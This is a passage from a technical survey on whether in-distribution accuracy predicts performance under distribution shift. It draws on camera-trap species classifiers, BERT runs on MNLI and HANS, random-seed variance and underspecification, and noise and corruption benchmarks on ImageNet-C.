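| 10 bobcats called foxes | 99% | 0.65 |
| 40 deer called foxes | 96% | 0.93 |

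Accuracy and macro F1 rank the models in opposite orders. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) found a similar gap between the two measures in practice. A pretrained network reached 62% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.28, and it never recognised 26 of the 90 species.

Macro F1 does not fully remove the effect of species frequencies, because a common species supplies more pictures that a model can mistake for a rare one, which lowers the rare one's precision. It is also noisy, because one picture changes the recall of a species with ten test pictures by ten percentage points, and that species counts as much as one with thousands.

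### Two trends in one data set

The iWildCam data in the WILDS benchmark come from many more cameras than the Terra Incognita data. Models train on 129,809 pictures from 243 cameras around the world and choose among 182 labels, including "no animal". The ID test uses 8,154 other pictures from the same cameras, and the OOD test uses 42,791 pictures from 48 new cameras.

Miller and colleagues plotted macro F1 on the two test sets and found one linear trend for 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet (R squared 0.881) and a different one for 63 networks trained from scratch (R squared 0.536). Some of the scatter is measurement error because many species have ten or fewer test pictures, which is also why the reported confidence intervals are wide.

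Pretraining raised both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on the satellite images too, but there the pretrained networks stayed on the same line as the others. Miller and colleagues conjecture that training on ImageNet's varied photographs helps a network handle unfamiliar camera angles. That would help at a new camera site but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

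Weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small during training, also shifted the relation. Pretrained networks fine-tuned with some weight decay lay above the line for those without it, meaning they did better at new cameras than networks with the same ID score but no weight decay. However, the networks with the highest scores on both tests used no weight decay, so choosing models only by their distance above the line would have missed the best ones.

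An ID score is therefore a reasonable guide to OOD performance among pretrained networks with similar training settings. It is a weaker guide when the networks differ in pretraining or weight decay, because two networks with the same ID score may lie on different lines.

### The same new cameras, a different ID test

In an appendix, Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment on an earlier version of iWildCam. Both versions test models on cameras absent from training. The earlier version randomly assigns individual pictures from the training cameras to the training set or the ID test set, whereas the later version keeps all pictures from the same date together.

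Camera traps shoot in bursts. Suppose a camera takes five frames of one passing deer, and a random tenth of all pictures goes into the ID test set while the rest go into training. If one of the five frames lands in the test set, the chance that the other four all land there too is only one in 10,000. The model has therefore almost certainly trained on a near-copy of that test picture, with the same deer in front of the same bush.

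With the random split, the relation between the two scores was much weaker. The fine-tuned networks all had similarly high ID scores, but their scores at new cameras varied widely, so they formed a nearly vertical line on the plot. A network can do well on such an ID test by memorising bursts, so the test cannot distinguish networks that recognise deer at any camera from those that recognise only the particular deer they were trained on.

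The earlier experiment also used smaller pictures, slightly different training settings and no filter for mislabelled empty frames, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the split. Miller and colleagues are still confident that the split is the main cause. The filter probably explains little of the difference, since it raised R squared by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the later version.

A weak correlation can therefore come from a poor ID test as well as from the shift. The pathology slides have a similar weakness, because their ID patches overlap with training patches. Splitting the camera images by date doesn't entirely remove the problem, since empty frames from consecutive mornings look much alike.

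### One training site instead of hundreds

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one of four Terra Incognita sites and tested them on another. None of the 12 combinations showed a clear linear relation between accuracy at the two sites. In some, every network did badly at the test site. In others, including training at site 46 and testing at site 38, the two accuracies showed no apparent pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues later identified a subset of pictures at site 46 on which the relation fails.

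In the same study, the same kinds of network did show a clear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on iWildCam. The average drop in accuracy at new sites differs just as sharply between the two datasets. The error rate of DeiT, a vision transformer, rose from 12.7% at its own Terra Incognita site to 66.1% at the others, but only from 27.5% to 28.9% on iWildCam.

Beery and colleagues found that accuracy at new sites was stable once they trained on more than two sites, up to their maximum of ten. They expected the gap in accuracy between familiar and new sites to narrow only with far more than ten. Having too few training cameras is still an obvious possible cause of the gap, because a network that has seen every coyote against one hillside may not learn to separate the animal from the background.

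The number of test cameras may matter as much for the correlation. Suppose each network's score at a single site is typically 7 points off the line, and these deviations are independent across sites. Its average over 48 equally weighted sites would then typically be only about 1 point off. Networks could therefore fall close to the line on iWildCam as a whole even if they scatter widely around it at each camera. An organisation monitoring dozens of sites could rely on the line, but one monitoring a single site might not be able to.

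### Current systems at unseen sites

BioCLIP 2's average accuracy obscures large differences between cameras. Jeon and colleagues tested the model on all 546 cameras without training it on their pictures, but gave it a list of the species to expect. Its per-species accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and lay between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The model's confidence only moderately predicted which cameras it would do well on.

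*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compares four current systems on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA and SpeciesNet first find the animal and then classify the cropped image, while the two YOLO models do both in one pass.

| System | Training pictures | Correct species, all | Correct species, Malawi | Animal found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
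| DeepFaune-SSA | 52,292, regional | 90.1% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| YOLOv10x | Same regional data | 55.6% | 48.8% | 76.6% |
| YOLO26x | Same regional data | 54.7% | 46.9% | 75.5% |
| SpeciesNet | Over 65 million, global | 53.0% | 34.2% | 97.7% |

DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 91.3% across savanna, desert and woodland, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one kind of background. The YOLO models were trained on the same regional data but did far worse, so training on the region's animals was not enough. They failed mainly by missing the animal altogether.

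SpeciesNet's score is low partly because Fergus counts correct but broad labels as wrong. SpeciesNet gives these labels when its confidence is low, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, and Fergus counts them as wrong because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. They made up another 31.7% of SpeciesNet's answers, and counting them as right would raise its score to about 85%.

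The species mix also differs from that of a real site, because Fergus took at most 1,000 pictures per species from each of the three collections. Some errors still reflect a change in which species are present. DeepFaune-SSA labelled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos, though the collections contain no giant pangolins or bongos.

DeepFaune-SSA's classifier had a macro F1 of 0.991 on ID pictures from held-out cameras, and the whole system had a macro F1 of 0.902 in the three countries. It is hard to tell from these scores how much performance was lost, because the ID score covers only crops in which someone had already located the animal.

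The choice of labels can change which system scores highest. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) tested a version of DeepFaune adapted to British species on 20,212 pictures from volunteers in Britain. It scored 88.8%, against 56.5% for the original DeepFaune, whose labels are coarser and include, for example, only one for both red and grey squirrels. When both were scored on the coarser labels, the original scored 91.4% and the adapted version still scored 88.8%, but the difference was not significant once the analysis accounted for similarities among pictures from the same contributor. Before the test, Fergus found that 4.8% of the candidate pictures were already in the training archive and removed every sequence containing one.

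*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a systematic review of AI for camera traps, found that 62% of studies test performance beyond their training data, and that this share shows no upward trend over the years. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, acknowledges that the detector's strong results on held-out pictures do not by themselves show that it will work at a new site or with a new camera model.

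## Language inference: identical training, different behaviour

On the tissue slides, networks that differed only in their random seed scored quite differently at the new hospital. A language task shows the same effect on a larger scale, and its test sentences are simple enough to show what the models get wrong.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", while a premise that someone lives in a town and a hypothesis that they have a house there are neutral. A common training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a crowdsourced collection of such pairs from several kinds of text.

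### When shared words mislead

If every word of an MNLI hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such training pairs labelled entailment and only 261 with another label. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can get those right by also checking for negation, without learning that word order matters.

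The HANS test set (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is designed to detect whether a model assumes that one sentence implies another because they share words. One of its pairs has the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The words are the same, but the premise does not imply the hypothesis.

HANS contains 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. In half of the templates, the hypothesis follows from the premise. Neutral and contradiction count as one label, non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that infers entailment from shared words gets nearly every pair right when the hypothesis follows and nearly every pair wrong when it doesn't. Unfamiliar words are unlikely to explain a failure, because the vocabulary is ordinary and the verbs in the trickier constructions appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant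 use.

BERT, an early pretrained language model, was the strongest of the four models in the study. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it did well on MNLI's test set but scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object.

### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data for three epochs. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

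On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs whose words overlap but whose hypothesis does not follow, they scored between 5% and 55%. This category has five sentence types:

| Sentence type | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
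| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The most variable type uses prepositional phrases. For example, "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" does not imply "The doctors saw the manager".

Every run scored at least 93% on overlapping pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, so the better runs were not simply answering "non-entailment" more often. Some runs must therefore have learned to use word order in sentences where others did not.

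Every run failed on the passive sentences, though, whatever its seed, and accuracy varied much less in the other five HANS categories. When all runs fail alike, the likely cause is something they share, such as the training data or BERT's pretraining.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about these 100 models. The runs that did relatively well on the overlap sentences and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. The seed therefore seems to affect which of several distinct solutions a run reaches, rather than adding a little noise to a single solution.

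### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that such differences between runs are a sign of underspecification, which they found in every application they examined. When many models fit the training task equally well, an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one a developer gets.

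A simple epidemic model illustrates the problem. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.2 and D = 10 give growth of 0.1 a day, and so do β = 0.6 and D = 2. But the peak share of people infected at once depends on the product R = βD:

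peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R) / R

The first pair of values predicts a peak of about 15% of the population, and the second about 1.5%. A study of how long patients stay infectious would show which is right, but more early case counts of the same kind would not.

The coloured digits were different because following colour gave the best ID accuracy, so every well-trained network should have had the same fault. When training is underspecified, a model with near-optimal ID accuracy may also do well after the shift, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore expect that adding a requirement need not lower ID accuracy. In a preliminary test, they removed the time of day from the inputs of a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients, and its ID performance stayed the same.

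To detect underspecification, they retrain a model several times with small changes, usually only to the seed, and confirm that the ID scores are nearly equal. They compare the models on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ID test does not cover. Some stress tests measure accuracy separately for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use shifted data, such as retinal images from a new type of camera. A third kind changes one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the output and checks whether the output changes.

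In one of their examples, they built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model needs only one from each cluster, and each model used a different selection. The models did about equally well on British test data but varied much more on people whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

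In another example, from image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger network with far more pretraining data was more accurate on both, but its accuracy still varied by 0.8 points on pixelated pictures and 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast.

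They also repeated the HANS experiment with a larger BERT, pretraining five copies from different seeds and fine-tuning each 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, and the rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results. MNLI accuracy predicted performance on sentences with spelling mistakes somewhat better, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. HANS scores were also nearly unrelated to scores on the other stress tests, so a model that does well on HANS is not necessarily more robust overall.

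### Separating real differences from test noise

Two equally good models can get different scores because a test set is only a sample. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent examples, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Chance will rarely move a score by more than 0.6 points, so a spread of tens of points needs another cause. For the most variable HANS sentence type, with 1,000 pairs and a mean accuracy of 41%, the standard error is 1.6 points, but the measured standard deviation was 18 points.

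Each MNLI score has a standard error of about 0.37 points, so 100 independent scores would typically span almost 2 points by chance alone. The runs spanned only 1.2 points, which gives no reason to think that any run was really better than another on MNLI.

The span is smaller than expected by chance because the formula assumes a fresh test set for each run, but all the runs used the same one. Every run got the same 6,526 MNLI pairs right and the same 526 wrong. These pairs, 72% of the total, cannot contribute to differences in accuracy between runs.

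Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, uses this fact to estimate how much runs really differ. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get example i wrong. If the runs' errors on different examples are independent, the variance of their test scores is

noise variance = (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An example that half the runs get wrong contributes 0.25 to the sum, and one that all runs get right contributes nothing. Subtracting this noise from the observed variance, and multiplying by n/(n − 1), estimates the variance in true accuracy.

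Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would produce 0.145. The standard deviation of true accuracy was therefore only about 0.03 points, even though the best run scored 1.4 points above the worst. As a check, Jordan split the test set in two. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by 0.02 points. When a seed scores best on an ordinary test set, its lead is therefore mostly due to luck.

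This does not carry over to shifted test sets. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real variation between them on five test sets:

| Test set | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, the close replica | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, with many sketch-like images | 0.181 points |
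| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

Runs that are practically equal on ImageNet therefore differ on sketches, but much less than BERT runs differ on HANS. Among 50 runs, one would expect some pair to differ by more than a point on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas BERT runs differed by up to 72 points on a single HANS sentence type. Jordan leaves open why the variation grows under a shift.

The finding also fails when training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task, and the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. For the larger model, using an ordinary validation set to pick the best of several runs can therefore improve true accuracy.

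### What a narrow band of dots can tell

A scatter plot of the 100 BERT runs, with MNLI accuracy on the x-axis and HANS accuracy on the y-axis, would show a vertical band. By the formula used for the tissue slides, the narrow range of MNLI scores would tend to keep R squared low even if the two accuracies were related.

The R squared between ID and OOD accuracy can be misleading. For ImageNet and its replica ImageNet-V2, it was 0.996 across Miller and colleagues' varied models, but below 0.01 across Jordan's 1,000 networks, which differed only in their random seed. The test sets were the same, but Jordan's networks had almost no real differences in ID accuracy for ImageNet-V2 accuracy to track.

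The same calculation works for BERT. Suppose each extra point of MNLI accuracy raised HANS accuracy by five points. The runs' MNLI scores have a standard deviation of perhaps 0.25 points, so this effect would produce a standard deviation of 1.25 points on HANS. The observed standard deviation was 12 points on the overlap sentences where the hypothesis does not follow. R squared would therefore be about 0.01, which 100 runs could not reliably distinguish from zero. The near-zero correlation means that MNLI accuracy cannot help to choose among these runs, but it doesn't show how a model with 10 points more on MNLI would do on HANS.

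Teney and colleagues criticise a study of another benchmark, Spawrious, for keeping only models with top ID scores, which removed the variation needed to see a trend in either direction. Every method in the study was tuned for ID accuracy and reached 98–99%, and the study reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

The spread between runs also makes a single run weak evidence about a training method. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17. A new method could beat the old one by 15 points on these sentences by chance. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 5 points. The BERT model in the original HANS study scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, but the later 100 runs averaged 19%. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating a stress-test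 result as a fact about one trained model, not about its architecture or learning algorithm.

### A falling trend across training methods

Changing the training data moves ID accuracy much more than changing the seed, and a trend then has room to appear. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in five ways on SNLI, an inference data set based on image captions. They tested each model on SNLI and on ten OOD measures, three of them from HANS. The last two columns below average their results separately for HANS and for the other seven:

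| Training method | SNLI (ID) | All ten OOD measures | HANS | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.6% | 61.7% | 46.1% | 68.4% |
| Adding MNLI data | 87.8% | 63.3% | 50.8% | 68.7% |
| Adding altered copies of sentences | 87.2% | 63.1% | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| Correcting for a known bias | 81.8% | 63.4% | 51.2% | 68.6% |
| Removing the easiest 90% of the data | 62.6% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 68.4% |

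Teney and colleagues read these results as a clear inverse correlation on all three groups of OOD tests. The average over all ten measures supports this reading: it rises by 4 points while ID accuracy falls by 27. But almost all of that rise comes from HANS. The average over the other seven measures stays within 0.3 points regardless of ID accuracy, so the relationship there looks closer to flat than inverse.

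The trend on HANS also depends heavily on the last method, which uses simple classifiers to find the examples that are easiest to label and discards them, on the theory that these are most likely to contain shortcuts. Discarding them should help on HANS, where the shortcut fails, and hurt on SNLI, where it still works. But the method also keeps only a tenth of the training data, which could lower ID accuracy by itself, so giving up the shortcut may not account for all of the 27-point drop. The three methods in the middle gain only about 5 points on HANS. Gokhale and colleagues report a single score for each, and differences of that size could plausibly come from random seeds alone.

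In the same study, however, filtering lowered OOD accuracy in question answering and image classification. Teney and colleagues suggest that the question-answering shifts were milder, and note that ID and OOD accuracy rose together there.

### Seed variance in larger language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely repeat fine-tuning runs on large models because each is expensive. It used three seeds to check whether models' cognitive biases were stable.

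*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on language benchmarks. The variance in accuracy was 12.83 on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 0.07 on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same. If the accuracies are in percent, the standard deviations are about 3.6 and 0.3 points. The paper suggests that stable results may come from larger data sets or simpler decisions. The benchmarks use ordinary test sets, so these figures do not show how much more the models would differ after a shift.

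The problem persists in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek by training only a small number of added weights. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data sets or training recipes it compared. The largest effect was 6.3 points, which the study estimates would take about 11 seeds per version to confirm. A difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

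Even within this one model, the seed affected some behaviours and not others. Across the same three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

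## Noise and other corruptions added to images

When a program corrupts the images in an existing test set, researchers know exactly how each shifted image differs from its original, whereas a new hospital or camera site changes many things at once and nobody knows exactly what they are. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard test sets of this kind in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the test set. They also added four more types for choosing between models, and a smaller edition, CIFAR-10-C. They ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because this would overstate how well a network copes with unfamiliar ones.

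Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on each corruption by summing its error rates over the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over the 15 corruption types, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error fell to 76.7. They attribute most of this gain to better accuracy in general, as one would expect if the networks lay on a line relating clean accuracy to corrupted accuracy. DenseNet-121 was one exception, with a higher error rate than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but a lower mean corruption error (73.4).

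### Which corruptions keep the line

An average over 15 corruptions can hide large differences between them. Miller and colleagues plotted all 19 types in CIFAR-10-C separately and named eight with a very clean line, each with an R squared of at least 0.94. The table sorts them by family, with R squared in parentheses for three types:

| Family | Corruptions | Very clean line |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness, spatter | All five (fog 0.990, brightness 0.940) |
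| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression, saturation | Elastic stretching, saturation |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian | Defocus |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle | None (Gaussian 0.44) |

Several of the other eleven corruptions show no linear trend at all. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which used networks from the same collection and pooled the five severities, reported similar values of 0.995 for fog and 0.974 for snow. But for Gaussian noise, *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks with 92–95% accuracy on clean images scored anywhere from about 10%, which is chance level, to 50% on noisy ones.

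### Grain and blotches

Miller and colleagues suspected that the noise's covariance was responsible, meaning how much the noise varies in each direction and which pixels vary together. They tested the same CIFAR-10 models on images with two kinds of Gaussian noise of similar magnitude. The first, isotropic noise, varies equally in every direction, so each pixel gets an independent random number and the picture looks grainy. The second had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so this noise changes them together and looks more like soft blotches than grain.

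R squared was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with matched noise. Both plots used the same models with the same ID accuracies, so a narrow range of ID accuracies can't explain the difference. Baek and colleagues repeated the comparison with agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer. Agreement on noisy images also followed agreement on clean images more closely when the noise was matched.

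### Why isotropic noise breaks the line

A linear classifier is enough to show the mechanism. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the features x of a picture follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·m and covariance S. The classifier has weights w and answers with the sign of w·x. This score has mean y(w·m) and variance wᵀSw, so

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = w·m / √(wᵀSw)

Isotropic noise adds the same variance v to every feature and leaves the means alone:

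Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = w·m / √(wᵀSw + v|w|²)

Here |w|² is the squared length of the weight vector. The ratio of the first value to the second is √(1 + v|w|²/wᵀSw). All classifiers lie on one line only if this ratio is the same for every w, which requires S to be a multiple of the identity matrix. S does not have this form for images, because clean images vary more in some directions than in others.

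In one example, m = (1, 0.1), S = diag(1, 0.01) and v = 0.25. The second feature's class means are ten times closer together than the first's, but its spread is also ten times smaller, so the two features are equally informative on clean data. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is half the spread of the first feature and five times that of the second.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean | Isotropic noise | Noise with covariance S/4 |
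|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the first feature | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Reads only the second feature | (0, 1) | 84.1% | 57.8% | 81.4% |
| Best possible on clean data | (1, 10) | 92.1% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| Best possible under isotropic noise | (1, 0.48) | 85.2% | 82.0% | 82.5% |

The first two classifiers are equally accurate on clean data but almost 24 points apart under isotropic noise, so they would form a vertical line on a scatter plot. The third has the highest clean accuracy because it uses both features fully, which requires a large weight on the small one. That weight amplifies isotropic noise, so under this noise the third classifier is 16.5 points less accurate than the one that ignores the second feature.

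Noise with a covariance proportional to S can't reorder them. Noise with covariance cS multiplies the variance of every score by 1 + c, which divides every probit value by √(1 + c). The last column uses c = 0.25.

Every feature in this example keeps the same relationship to the class, unlike the colour of the digits, whose relationship reverses. The second feature still indicates the right class on average, but the noise is so much larger than the feature that a classifier can hardly detect it. The models differ in how much they rely on such faint features.

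### Fine detail as the faint feature

In photographs, the faint features are mostly fine detail. A picture is a sum of patterns of different spatial frequency, from broad areas of light and colour (low) to changes from one pixel to the next (high). In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how much of each frequency pictures and corruptions contain. Natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so increasing noise overwhelms fine detail long before it hides the broad shapes.

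Networks can classify images using high-frequency detail alone. Yin and colleagues removed all but the highest frequencies from ImageNet pictures, leaving images that were nearly invisible to people, but a network trained on them still reached over 50% accuracy. Ordinary training does not penalize the use of these features, since they also help on clean test pictures.

Frequency only partly explains which corruptions in the table preserve the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Fog preserves it and alters mainly the low frequencies, where images already vary a lot. But the eight corruptions with a very clean linear trend include defocus blur, which removes fine detail, and exclude contrast changes, which are also concentrated in the low frequencies. The effects of contrast changes and blur depend on the image, so the formula for independent added noise does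 not strictly apply to them. Miller and colleagues present their Gaussian model as a starting point and leave open why fog and the CIFAR-10 replicas give such precise linear trends.

### Training on noisy pictures

Data augmentation can use noise as well as the colour changes tried on tissue slides. In the example, a classifier trained with added isotropic noise learns the covariance S + vI instead of S, where I is the identity matrix. The best weights are then in the fourth row of the table instead of the third. Clean accuracy falls from 92.1% to 85.2%, while noisy accuracy rises from 64.9% to 82.0%. This classifier would lie far above a line fitted to ordinary models, so it would have high effective robustness. A plot that mixes models with and without such training would show more scatter, or even a falling trend.

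A penalty on large weights works similarly, because it limits |w|², the term that the noise multiplies. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 features, a few of them faint, and found that the linear classifiers that did well under added noise were those with a stronger penalty on squared weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute values did not have this effect.

Deep networks show the same trade-off. Yin and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with Gaussian noise of varying strength and others on pictures with small deliberate pixel changes (adversarial training). Both methods made the networks rely less on high frequencies. They improved accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur but lowered it under fog and contrast changes. For the most severe contrast change, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with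 frequency biased models* (2021) reports that augmentation aimed at high frequencies also considerably reduces accuracy on clean pictures, because the network gives up features that were useful for classifying them.

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on noise that resembles fog protects a network against fog. They used random noise with the same strength as fog at each frequency. Training on it lowered accuracy on the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, and also lowered accuracy at every milder level. Matching the frequencies is evidently not enough to make two corruptions affect a network in the same way.

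*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) measures the similarity between augmentations and corruptions in a learned feature space. Error on a corruption tends to be lower when the augmentation is closer to it in that space. The paper also introduces new corruptions unlike those in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse on them. A network's position above the line for one corruption may therefore reflect its augmentation's similarity to that corruption, and is weak evidence of how the network will perform on an unfamiliar one.

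### Restoring the line at test time

Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation can restore the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy without changing the original training. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal features using means and variances stored during training. Test-time adaptation replaces these values with ones computed from the unlabelled test images. Some versions, such as TENT, also adjust the layers to make the network's predictions more confident.

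The Gaussian theory predicts that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fall on a perfect line when a shift rescales the class means and covariance without changing their direction or shape. Kim and colleagues tested this condition by measuring how similar the means and covariances of features just before the final layer were for clean and noisy images. A similarity of 1 means that only the scale has changed.

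| Networks, CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | R squared of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, not adapted | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| No normalisation | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Batch normalisation, adapted | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Elsewhere the study gives the first R squared as 0.39, which would put those networks above the ones with no normalisation. Both values are far below the 0.99 reached after adaptation. The theory also predicts the slope of the line from the amount of rescaling. For the adapted networks, the predicted slope was 0.751 and the measured slope was 0.758.

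This is good evidence that the geometry of the features matters, but it does not isolate the effect of covariance. Noise leaves the class means unchanged in the linear example, but in these networks it changed their direction as well as the covariance, and adaptation corrected both at once.

Adaptation usually raises accuracy as well. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), TENT raised average accuracy over the 15 main corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from 86.9% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the most severe. But higher accuracy does not explain why the line returns, because on ImageNet-C images with shot noise, Kim and colleagues' adapted networks lay close to a line even though they were still about 40 points less accurate than on clean images.

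### Larger pictures and current models

Miller and colleagues found that many corruptions give a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but left the reason as an open question. The trend can still be weak on ImageNet-C's larger images. In Kim and colleagues' tests, R squared for shot noise on ImageNet-C was at most 0.4 before adaptation.

The relation is also loose among recent large vision models. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a model of that name, compares it with others by training a linear classifier on each model's frozen features. The table shows the seven models with an ImageNet accuracy above 87%, along with their accuracy on the ImageNet replica and their error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

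| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 19.6 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 80.2% | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 79.5% | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 79.3% | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 24.1 |

Across these seven models, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on the replica but only −0.16 with corruption error. The comparison covers few models and a range of just two points, so it is weak evidence about less accurate models. Two weaker models in the same study, Web-DINO and Franca, have higher corruption errors than most of the seven, and including them strengthens the correlation with corruption error to −0.69. Among the best models, however, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on the replica well but is almost no help in predicting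 corruption error.

Some of the differences may come from the models' training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large collections of web images already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out of distribution for models trained on them. Exposure to corrupted images can't fully explain the differences, since PEcore and SigLIP 2 were both trained on images paired with text but differ by 7.3 points in corruption error.

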